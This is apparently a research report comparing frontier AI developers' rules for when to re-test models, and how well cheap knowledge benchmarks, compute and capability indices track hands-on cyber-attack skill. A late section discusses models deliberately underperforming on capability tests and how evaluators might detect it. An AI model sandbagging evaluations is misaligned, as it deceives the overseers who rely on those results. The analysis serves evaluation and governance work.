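Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last model to receive one. A model met this standard if it had either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Anthropic counted the new methods in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could still order it.

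This baseline prevents drift, but the meaning of the multiple changed. In 2023, Anthropic tied effective compute to measures such as loss. By 2025, a fourfold rise meant an improvement on automated tests in risk-relevant areas as large as the gain from training the older model with four times the compute. The trigger was now a change in capability, expressed in units of compute. Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, on data from fields such as coding and science. If reinforcement learning later made the model a better hacker, that figure would not rise, and only the six-month limit would trigger a re-test.

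Under a footnote, if a model came out just below a threshold, the Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. This is close to the shrinking multiple that the arithmetic of long attacks supports.

However, the policy had no threshold for hacking to test against, only thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research. Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list for "ongoing assessment" because it did not yet know where a threshold should be, and it promised cyber tests either before or after deployment. It could therefore have complied with its policy and first tested a new model's hacking skill when customers were already using it. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 cyber report nonetheless lists Anthropic's description of cyber operations as a capability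 threshold.

Google DeepMind also dropped its numerical triggers for re-testing in 2025. It committed instead to testing its most powerful models regularly, with alert levels low enough to leave a safety margin until the next round of tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model reaches DeepMind's cyber threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale".

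Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February that it had completely rewritten its policy. The July 2026 version sets no compute multiple as a trigger for re-testing. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

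A system card, the document that developers publish with a new model, can count as such a public analysis. If every release comes with a card that analyses these risks, the baseline moves each time. A series of moderate improvements might then never count as significant, and only the regular Risk Report would cover their combined effect.

The July version of Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, but still none for hacking. A large gain in hacking skill might make a model "significantly more capable" and so trigger an analysis, but the policy does not require that analysis to discuss hacking. Anthropic does run cyber tests, and the Frontier Model Forum lists two hands-on benchmarks, CyberGym and Cybench, among those the company cites. However, the policy does not specify which change to a model would make Anthropic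 repeat its cyber tests.

Anthropic defends the looser wording by saying that nobody can yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It acknowledges the drawback that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment.

### OpenAI's four examples and the unexpected gain

OpenAI moved from a number to judgement in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already deals with the risks. The company gives four examples of such "covered" deployments:

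- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agentic system, including significant ones in internal use only, that substantially advances the frontier of capability
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update or a distilled model with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

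This list covers more than a compute rule would, because a model can need new tests even if its weights haven't changed. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which also allowed more frequent releases. OpenAI therefore runs automated "scalable evaluations" on every covered model and adds "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming, when its Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. The group, which is made up of company leaders, also decides whether the framework applies in unclear cases.

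None of the examples mentions a larger inference budget or a better scaffold that a customer builds. OpenAI tries to allow for these during testing by using the best available scaffolds and the most capable settings. It also treats any single test result as a lower bound. If elicitation techniques improve afterwards, it reassesses its evaluations "as needed", but it sets no date or size of improvement that would prompt a reassessment.

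A footnote to the fourth example sets a default for small changes. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a model that it fine-tunes, distils or quantizes from one it has already placed below its High threshold, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. (To quantize a model is to store its weights at lower numerical precision, which makes it cheaper to run.) The default is sensible for quantization, which teaches a model nothing new, but less safe for fine-tuning, which can produce large gains on some tasks at little cost. The footnote also treats a parent model far below the High threshold the same as one just under it.

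Both the fourth example and the footnote depend on knowledge that usually comes from testing. A gain can be unexpected only if someone made a forecast, and no one will notice it without some kind of measurement. OpenAI promises scalable evaluations for covered models, but whether an incremental update is covered can depend on how much it has improved, so the fourth example, read literally, relies on a result that no one is required to produce.

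OpenAI could close this gap by running a small, fixed set of hacking tasks on every update and recording the expected score beforehand. If earlier updates had raised the success rate by 0 to 4 percentage points, a rise of 12 points would be a clear surprise and would justify a full cyber evaluation. The tokens for such a set would cost little. Without it, the first sign of a jump has to come from a general benchmark, an observant employee or a user.

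Developers have made forecasts like this part of their policies before. In 2023, Anthropic committed to forecasting a model's capabilities before each training run. Its 2025 policy called for informal estimates of how much test results would improve by the next round with further training and elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers that monitor a few leading indicators during training and look more closely when a model departs from the pattern of earlier generations. These developers also investigate unexpectedly low scores, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

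The fourth example would also be clearer without the word "unexpectedly". If OpenAI fine-tunes a model on security work and correctly predicts a large gain, the gain is significant but not unexpected, so the example's wording would exclude it. The framework's general rule would still cover the model if it had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and the footnote refers only to a "significant increase".

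The general rule also triggers fewer evaluations once a model has reached High. If the safeguards report already covers the risks at that level, the rule requires a new evaluation of an update only if the update might reach Critical. This avoids many needless tests, but it relies on safeguards designed for a model just past the High threshold still working when the model has become a much better hacker.

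In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework in use. Under the new document, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, which may include the release of an updated model or a reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. This wording commits OpenAI to very little. The document is more exact about cyber thresholds, which it divides into three tiers. The upper two closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework.

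### The rules side by side

| Rule | Signal watched | Size of change | Time backstop | Who decides | Treatment of cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Effective compute | Fourfold | 3 months | Fixed rule | One kind of misuse, no trigger of its own |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Effective compute | Twofold | No fixed interval | Fixed rule | Separate risk category |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Effective compute | Sixfold | Limit on fine-tuning progress | Fixed rule | Separate capability levels |
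| Anthropic, 2025 | Automated tests, in units of effective compute | Fourfold | 6 months of new methods | Fixed rule; Responsible Scaling Officer can order more | "Ongoing assessment", no threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chance of reaching a threshold, including after changes in deployment | "Significant" or "substantial" | None | Safety Advisory Group in doubtful cases | High and Critical thresholds |
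| Frontier Model Forum, February 2026 (suggestion) | Compute, then benchmarks against a reference model | "Material" | None | The developer | Written for cyber |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Updated model or changed risk profile | "Material" | Check every 6 months | OpenAI | Three tiers |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability compared with models already analysed | "Significantly more capable" | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Anthropic; chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve reports | No threshold |

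The later rules replace numbers with words such as "significantly", and the company that wants to release the model decides whether they apply. This makes it only somewhat harder for outsiders to hold a company to its policy, because they could not verify effective compute either. But a number does restrain a company internally, because an employee who knows that the effective compute figure is 4.3 can point to the rule. The meaning of "significantly" is easier to dispute in the week before a launch.

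The new wording in OpenAI's 2025 framework also has the advantage that it can require a test when OpenAI gives an old model major new features, which a fixed compute multiple would not do. Still, no rule in the table sets a number for tool access or the inference budget, although a developer could count both exactly.

### The Frontier Model Forum's two steps for cyber

The Frontier Model Forum suggests filtering models by compute, then comparing those that pass the filter with a reference model on benchmarks, to find "a material change in general capability relevant to the risk domain". Developers choose the compute cut-off and the benchmarks, and decide what counts as "material". Anthropic's 2025 rule shows one way to define "material", as it expressed test results as a multiple and set the limit at four.

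If the comparison shows that the new model is weaker than one the developer has judged safe without safeguards, the assessment can end there, according to the Frontier Model Forum's guidance on capability assessments. If the new model is about as strong as one that needed safeguards, the developer can apply the same safeguards. A model that outperforms every reference model may need deeper tests, especially if it is near a threshold. Some developers also decide in advance that a certain performance gain will trigger fuller testing, however far the model seems from the threshold.

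The compute step is the weaker of the two. By Sam McCandlish's figures, a cut-off at 10²⁶ FLOP would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026 before anyone compared their capabilities. A lower cut-off would help. The capability comparison works better if the developer runs it late, when the results include the effects of post-training. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers often repeat cyber evaluations as close to deployment as possible for this reason.

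Neither step deals well with an ability that no earlier model had. For such abilities the Frontier Model Forum advises a separate assessment by experts, even when benchmark scores do not rise. For cyber, the Forum's other report offers a list of obstacles to attackers that the experts can check:

- planning an attack
- finding a previously unknown flaw and a way to exploit it
- writing complex malware
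- gaining further privileges inside a network
- attacking a well-defended target without human help

A developer could go through this list whenever it gives a model a new tool. Access to a command line might affect several items. A longer memory might help a model keep track of a large network in one product but affect none of the items in another. The list makes the expert judgement easier to check afterwards, because the developer has to record an answer for each item.

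The Forum counts question-and-answer tests among the usual cyber benchmarks but doesn't recommend using them alone to decide whether a full evaluation is necessary. In its incomplete list of the benchmarks its members cite publicly, Microsoft's only entry is SecBench, a test built mainly on multiple-choice questions, and Amazon's entries include several knowledge tests. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are all practical tasks in hacking or software engineering.

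### Duties in California and Europe after a model changes

Company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The Californian and European rules adopted the companies' reliance on judgement, and neither requires a new test after a fixed rise in compute.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, and their framework must explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Each company therefore sets its own trigger but is bound by the wording it publishes, which gives companies a reason to prefer vague commitments, since precise ones are easier to break. Anthropic's proposed federal transparency standard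 also depends on whether a developer has "substantially modified" a model.

The legal rules cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's governance framework includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework addresses thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An increase in a model's hacking skill can therefore matter for a legal report long before it matters under the Preparedness Framework.

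Compute still determines which models the laws in California and the EU cover. California's cut-off for a frontier model is 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Many Claude models may fall below it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's code of practice covers what happens after a change in more detail. Companies that sign it write a Model Report, in which they justify accepting a model's remaining risks. OpenAI says that, under the code, it carries out a new risk assessment and updates the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Its examples are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident.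 Post-training can therefore lead to a new assessment even if it adds almost no compute. As with OpenAI's "unexpectedly significant" gains, this depends on somebody noticing that the change is material.

METR's (2025) template for signatories includes a section for estimated timelines to higher risk tiers. A company that had predicted that it would take a year to reach the next tier could treat unusually fast progress as grounds for a new assessment.

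Every six months OpenAI also decides whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The first exception depends on how accurately the company measures capabilities. The second can leave the older model in use with an outdated report, even though people may have found better ways to elicit its capabilities.

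OpenAI can also skip the update if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the code. Among other conditions, the model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks than a reference model that the company already considers safe, apart from negligible differences. A quick comparison can therefore help excuse a company from a full update. For cyber risk, this is reasonable only if the benchmark scores rise and fall with hands-on hacking skill.

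## Comparisons across models: which cheap signal tracks hands-on hacking skill

The direct way to check whether a cheap score tracks hacking skill is to give the same models both a cheap test and a hands-on one. Researchers have published few such comparisons, and the samples are small. In these, knowledge tests separate weak models from strong ones but barely distinguish one strong model from another. General capability scores rank models fairly well, but small differences between scores are hard to tell from noise, and nobody seems to have checked the scores against hacking skill across many models.

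### How a knowledge screen works

WMDP's cyber questions follow the stages of an attack: scouting a target, finding a flaw and building an exploit for it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and consultants worked out what an attacker needs to know at each stage and wrote questions about it, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The first version has 2,225 cyber questions. About two-thirds concern finding flaws and building exploits, which is often the hardest stage. Many of these involve interpreting code or a record of network traffic, so the test requires some reasoning as well as recall.

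Each question has four options. A harmless question in this style might be:

> A record of network traffic shows a laptop sending short requests to port 53 on another machine. What is the laptop most likely doing? (A) Sending an email. (B) Looking up the address of a website. (C) Printing a document. (D) Copying a backup.

The correct answer is B. Li and colleagues count the letter to which a model assigns the highest probability, out of the four, as its answer. Random guessing scores about 25%.

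CyberMetric has about 10,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as cryptography and network security. CTIBench covers threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. CTFKnow, introduced in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), tests 1,996 pieces of knowledge from past hacking competitions, each with a multiple-choice and an open-ended question.

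To turn a score into a trigger, a developer sets a pass mark, say 70%, and runs a full cyber evaluation on any model that reaches it. If a model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of s per cent means it knows (s − 25)/75 of the answers, so a pass mark of 70% corresponds to knowing 60% of them. With 2,225 questions, sampling error is small, about 2 percentage points either side of a 70% score at 95% confidence. The pass mark is harder to choose, because the developer needs to know how much hacking skill goes with each score.

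### The same models on both kinds of test

The usual test of hands-on hacking skill is Cybench, a set of 40 tasks that Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took from professional capture-the-flag competitions. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, report results on Cybench and several knowledge tests for four models. Two of the models, alias0 and alias1, belong to Alias Robotics, where the researchers work.

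| Model | CyberMetric | SecEval (general security knowledge) | CTIBench, multiple choice | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 73% | 28% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 75% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 67% | 10% |

The four models' CyberMetric scores lie within 2 points of each other, but the best model solves three times as many Cybench tasks as the worst. A CyberMetric threshold of 88% would trigger a full evaluation of Qwen3-32B but not of GPT-5, which solved almost three times as many tasks. Cybench scores have a correlation of 0.12 with CyberMetric, −0.40 with SecEval and 0.48 with the CTIBench questions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Four models are far too few for a reliable correlation, but they show that similar knowledge scores can accompany very different hacking scores.

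xAI's models cover a wider range of knowledge scores. The company has published results on WMDP's cyber questions and Cybench for five of them, in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

| Model | WMDP, cyber questions | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 62% | 22.5% |
| Grok 4 | 79% | 43% |
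| Grok 4 Fast | 81% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 84% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 53% |

Here the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, is 0.70. The weakest and strongest models account for all of the agreement. Among the three in the middle, the one with the lowest knowledge score is the best at hacking.

The table's five models all come from one company, xAI, which limits the comparison. xAI also tested Grok Code Fast 1 in an agent set-up with tools such as search, which may have raised its knowledge score. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a score of 40% has a standard error of almost 8 points if we treat the tasks as a random sample. The gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 could easily be chance, though the gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast is less likely to be.

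A single model can also do well on knowledge tests and poorly on hands-on tasks. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 88% of CTFKnow's multiple-choice questions but solved only 19.5% of capture-the-flag tasks without document search. The model did substantially worse on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, so part of the gap exists because recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one.

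*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, 2026) re-analysed 180 runs of a hacking agent that received between 591 and 36,001 tokens of written guidance. Such guidance raises success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points across other fields, but here the benefit mostly disappeared, and in one setting the extra text made results worse. Chacko attributes this to the agent's tools, which returned fast and precise feedback that let it correct its mistakes without the guidance. The study covered only one agent with unusually well-designed tools, and written guidance is not the same as knowledge acquired in training. Still, the result fits the view that the ability to act on feedback matters more for these tasks than additional facts.

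### Training compute and loss as predictors

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared training compute with other predictors of benchmark scores, using 38 models and six general benchmarks. They fitted each predictor to older models, then used it to estimate the scores of newer ones.

| Predictor | Typical error, in percentage points |
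|---|---|
| One general factor calculated from the other benchmarks | 6.8 |
| Elo rating from users' votes between pairs of answers | 8.0 |
| Pretraining compute, adjusted for how efficiently developers used it | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

Compute was thus a useful predictor, but the two capability measures were better. The six benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics and graduate-level science, not hacking, and the compute figures left out post-training. The earlier *Safetywashing* (2024) suggests why compute did fairly well at the time. In its sample of chat models, scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, had a correlation of about 0.79 with general capability and 0.80 with training compute, so the two signals were then nearly interchangeable. That has become less likely as reinforcement learning has grown.

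Pimpale and colleagues also ran 17 models on Cybench, but they did not use the results to test directly how well training compute tracks hacking skill, because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models. A developer knows its own figures and could run this test privately.

Pimpale and colleagues instead forecast Cybench scores from release dates and Elo ratings. They predicted that in January 2026 the best models would solve 55% of the tasks with a simple scaffold and 66% with a better one. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The forecast was probably too low because it made no allowance for larger inference budgets, a limitation the researchers had warned about.

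Pretraining loss seems to be an even weaker signal, since OpenAI's loss figures barely changed during years in which models became much better at hacking. There seems to be no large comparison of loss with hacking scores.

### General capability indices

A general index combines many benchmarks into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In simplified form,

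expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the benchmarks share models, the index can compare models that never took the same test. The scale has no natural unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

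The case for such an index is that benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories). *Messier* (2026) gives stronger evidence that an index also reflects practical ability. It builds a separate scale from AI agents' results on individual tasks, which has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI across 74 models.

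The correlation is lower when the signal consists only of exam-style questions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), a score combining GPQA with the general knowledge test MMLU has a rank correlation of 0.60 with success on agent tasks across 20 models.

These correlations leave a lot of room for error. If both measures follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.84 means that they put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 82% of the time. At 0.60, they agree about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

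Neither study covers hacking alone, so a narrower signal, such as a coding benchmark, might track hacking skill better. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* mentions the argument that coding skill correlates strongly with cyber capability, so coding tests could help to assess it. The correlation is plausible because much of hacking is reading and writing code, and coding tests have the advantage of being easy to run automatically. But the claim still needs to be checked against figures for a range of models.

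In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI also built an index of hacking ability from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The index is much more relevant than the general ECI, but most of its benchmarks are hands-on tests, so a developer that had to run them to decide whether to test a model would already have done much of the testing.

### What noise does to small capability deltas

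On an index, the capability delta is the new model's C minus the reference model's C, and the trigger is a set number of points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out about 14 months apart and differ by 20 points, or roughly 1.4 points a month. At that pace, a 5-point trigger would fire every three and a half months.

The delta includes the errors in both models' estimates of C. If each estimate has a standard error of σ and the errors are independent, the delta has a standard error of σ√2, or about 1.4σ. The table gives the chance that a 5-point trigger fires for two illustrative values of σ.

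| True gain in points | Chance of a test if σ = 1 | Chance of a test if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 3 | 8% | 24% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 98% | 86% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 96% |

With the larger error, the developer misses one in seven models that have truly gained 8 points. If it lowered the trigger to 2 points, it would catch 86% of 5-point gains but also test 24% of models that had not improved.

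Real indices can be noisy. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) fits a similar index and finds that a single benchmark score typically deviates from the index's prediction by 0.449 on a logarithmic scale, or about 11 percentage points for a model expected to score 50%. Averaging many benchmarks reduces the error, but a new model usually has few published scores, so its estimate tends to be among the least certain.

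*The Price of Intelligence* moves uncertain capability estimates towards the typical capability of models released in the same month. This makes sense for a price index but would be a mistake in a re-testing trigger, because it would hide the unusually strong models for their date that the trigger is meant to detect. Estimates are uncertain even in Epoch AI's cyber index, which puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

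A developer can reduce the noise by running the same benchmarks, with the same prompts and scaffold, on both models. Errors that affect both equally then cancel out. The developer should also look at the component scores, because if a model has improved only at agent tasks, its unchanged results in writing and mathematics will hold down the overall index.

### Five ways a knowledge screen goes wrong

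Saturation is already a problem. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 on CyberMetric, and it scored 88%, so all five models, including the four in the earlier table, were between 87% and 89%. Large improvements look small near the top of a scale. A model that halves its errors moves only from 90% to 95%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) partly addresses this by discarding the questions that all three of the strongest reference models answer correctly. If those models each scored 91% on WMDP's cyber questions, between about 200 and 600 questions would remain, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. Some of these would probably have a faulty answer key.

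Developers have started to rely less on knowledge tests. xAI judged Grok 4.20's cyber risk on Cybench alone, although the model's knowledge score had reached 91%. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes only hands-on tests under cyber capabilities, with WMDP listed only for biology and chemistry. But hands-on tests also saturate. Epoch AI reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and a later version was much stronger, but several popular benchmarks were too near their ceiling to show how much stronger it was.

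WMDP is public, so its questions and answers can end up in training data, and a model may then score higher by memorising answers to questions it could not otherwise solve. This leakage causes false alarms under a fixed pass mark. Under a rule based on the change in score, it can also cause misses, because if the reference model has memorised the test, its successor's score has little room to rise.

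The effect is hard to measure, even in hands-on tests, where solutions to old competition tasks are often online. In *CTFusion* (2026), researchers told a hacking agent not to use prior knowledge of the specific task. With two models, its solve rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, a relative drop of 29%. Some of the original success therefore probably came from remembered solutions. But the instruction may also have discouraged the agent from using legitimate knowledge, so private questions are a better safeguard.

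Refusals have the opposite effect, because safety training teaches models to decline dangerous requests and an automatic grader usually counts a refusal as a wrong answer. A model that knows 80% of the answers but refuses 30% of the questions scores about 56%, below a pass mark of 70%. xAI removes its safeguards before running these tests. Li and colleagues take the most probable of the four answer letters, which also gets around an explicit refusal but works less well for models that reason at length before they answer.

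The same confusion arises in hands-on tests. In a joint exercise by several AI safety institutes, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), reviewers read transcripts to see whether the agent had failed to comply with the task, declared it impossible and given up, or run into a broken virtual machine. A failure for any of these reasons is weak evidence about the limits of the model's skill.

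Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect than a refusal, because the model simply gives a wrong answer. To underperform deliberately, the model would have to recognise that it is being tested. In 9% of its alignment audits, xAI found that Grok 4.20 mentioned that it might be in a test, and xAI warned that a model could be aware of a test without mentioning it. Those audits did not concern hacking and are not evidence that the model held back.

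A crude attempt to score low would be easy to spot. Blind guessing on 2,225 questions rarely yields less than 23%, so a lower score would suggest that the model knew the answers and avoided them. A careful model could aim for 65%, but an evaluator could then check whether it fails easy questions while answering hard ones. An evaluator with access to the model's internal activity could also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the correct answer from it. Li and colleagues used probes to check whether a model that had apparently forgotten dangerous material still held it, and the probes were barely more accurate than chance. They were studying a method for removing knowledge, so the result does not show that probes would expose a model that was hiding it.

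The most serious failure of question-and-answer tests is that they don't measure how well a model uses tools or carries out long tasks, because better questions cannot fix this. A model's score stays the same even if the developer later connects it to a command line. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) reviews published capture-the-flag benchmarks and finds that giving a model an agent scaffold always makes a bigger difference than moving to the next generation of model. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* also finds that missing tools and awkward test environments are major reasons models fail.

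A good score on hands-on tasks is indirect evidence of what a model could do in a real attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that capture-the-flag tasks do not require a model to stay hidden in a network or attack hardened targets. A knowledge test is even less direct, and a correlation with capture-the-flag success does not guarantee a correlation with success in real attacks. If capture-the-flag success had a correlation of 0.7 with both knowledge and success in real attacks, the correlation between knowledge and real attacks could still be zero.

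### Can a low score clear a weak model?

Supporters of knowledge screens can accept most of these objections and still defend using a low score to rule models out. In Li and colleagues' view, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still lack the reasoning ability to use what it knows. A developer could therefore skip the full evaluation after a low score and draw no conclusion from a high one.

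xAI's figures fit this idea. A pass mark of 70% would exempt only Grok Code Fast 1, which also has the lowest Cybench score of the five models. It still solved about 9 of the 40 tasks, so its low knowledge score did not mean it had no hacking skill.

Li and colleagues' check on whether WMDP is a good proxy also does not cover cyber. They held back 122 especially sensitive biology questions and found that two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions. This compares two sets of biology questions and involves no practical task.

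A model can also score low because it was trained to forget the subject the screen tests. Li and colleagues trained Yi-34B, a model with public weights, to forget hazardous knowledge, and its score on the cyber questions fell from 46% to 29%, close to chance. They acknowledge that their method does not stop someone who has a model's weights from teaching it the knowledge again. A developer that relied on the screen would exempt this model from further testing, even though an outsider could undo the training.

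Most importantly, the screen now saves little testing. In early 2024, Li and colleagues measured scores of 43% and 46% on the cyber questions for two of the better open models of their size, so a threshold of 70% would have exempted both. By late 2025, Qwen3-32B, an open model similar in size to the larger of those two, scored 88% on CyberMetric. The tests differ, but a threshold low enough to be safe would probably exempt very few new models from any leading developer, mainly small ones that nobody expected to be dangerous.

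A developer that still wants to use a low score to exempt models from full evaluation needs evidence from models that it exempted and then tested anyway. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of exempted models are dangerous, it would have to fully evaluate 59 of them and find that none are dangerous. Until then, the safest policy is to let a surprising rise in the score trigger a full evaluation, but not to let a low score cancel one that another signal has triggered.

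### From many models to one model line

A re-testing trigger compares a new model with an earlier one from the same developer, whereas most of the correlations above come from models of very different sizes and ages. Epoch AI warns that this difference in range matters, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. This raises the correlation between benchmarks even if they would rank two similar models differently.

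A standard formula from statistics shows how large the effect can be. If r is the correlation across all models, and the models in one line vary only u times as much on the cheap measure, the correlation within the line is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

provided that the underlying relation and the amount of scatter around it stay the same. With r at 0.84 and u at one quarter, the correlation falls to 0.36. A signal that ranks the whole field well may therefore be a poor guide to the next update.

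The relation between knowledge and hacking skill can also change. Across many models, the two rise together partly because larger models with better data improve at both, but a particular update may affect only one. For example, Alias Robotics describes its alias1 model as having stronger reasoning than alias0. Alias1 scores 31% on Cybench against alias0's 14%, and it solves 50% of the simulated network exercises instead of 30%. Yet on the knowledge tests, it scores 1 point higher on CyberMetric, 2 points lower on the CTIBench multiple-choice questions and 6 points lower on SecEval. No rule based on a meaningful rise in these knowledge scores would have triggered a re-test.

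From Grok 4 to Grok 4.1, by contrast, the knowledge score rose by 5 points, more than sampling error would explain, while the Cybench score fell by 4, which is within the noise. A trigger set at a 5-point rise in the knowledge score would have fired without any visible gain in hacking skill. From Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20, the knowledge score rose by 7 points and the Cybench score by 14.

Three updates are too few to establish how often a knowledge screen fails within a model line. To measure that, a developer would have to give both tests to a long series of its own versions, including those that set off no trigger, and compare the changes in score. Changing one thing at a time, such as the tools or a round of fine-tuning, would also help, because successive releases usually differ in many ways.

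## Experiments that leave the model unchanged: scaffolds, tools and inference budgets

Changes to a model's scaffold, tools or inference budget don't trigger a re-test under either compute rules or knowledge screens. In 2025 and 2026, researchers kept models' weights fixed and measured how much these changes improved the models' hacking. Some of the gains were as large as the gap between two generations of models.

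### Ten times the budget on a simulated network

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6. AISI ran them on "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network, and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. It counted the steps each model completed as its token use rose, up to 100 million tokens for the newer models. The table adds the average for Mythos Preview, which AISI tested on the same company network in April 2026.

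| Model | Average steps at 10 million tokens | Average steps at 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | no average published | 22 |

With a budget of 10 million tokens, eighteen months of new models added about 8 steps. Although only a change of model would normally lead to new tests, raising Opus 4.6's budget tenfold added about 6 steps, as did switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens.

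Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of steps (just under two for Opus 4.6). AISI saw no plateau, and the tenfold increase produced gains of up to 59%. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain, only money for the tokens.

The number of complete attacks changed more abruptly. No model AISI tested completed the attack on the company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that capped its tests at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no complete attacks by Mythos Preview, while AISI recorded 3 in 10 attempts at 100 million. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 7% to 65%.

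Step counts make partial attacks look more advanced than they are. The best run in the seven-model study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps account for only about 6 of the 14 hours that AISI then estimated a human expert would need for the whole attack. AISI has since raised that estimate to 20 hours. On the industrial range, the most recent models in the study averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps and never got past the third. Mythos Preview did not finish that range in April either, but it got stuck in the office-network part, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

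Both ranges start with the attacker already inside the network. They also have no active defenders, so they don't measure how much a larger budget would help against a well-defended target, where a long, noisy attack gives the defender more chances to notice it.

### Longer attempts at narrow tasks

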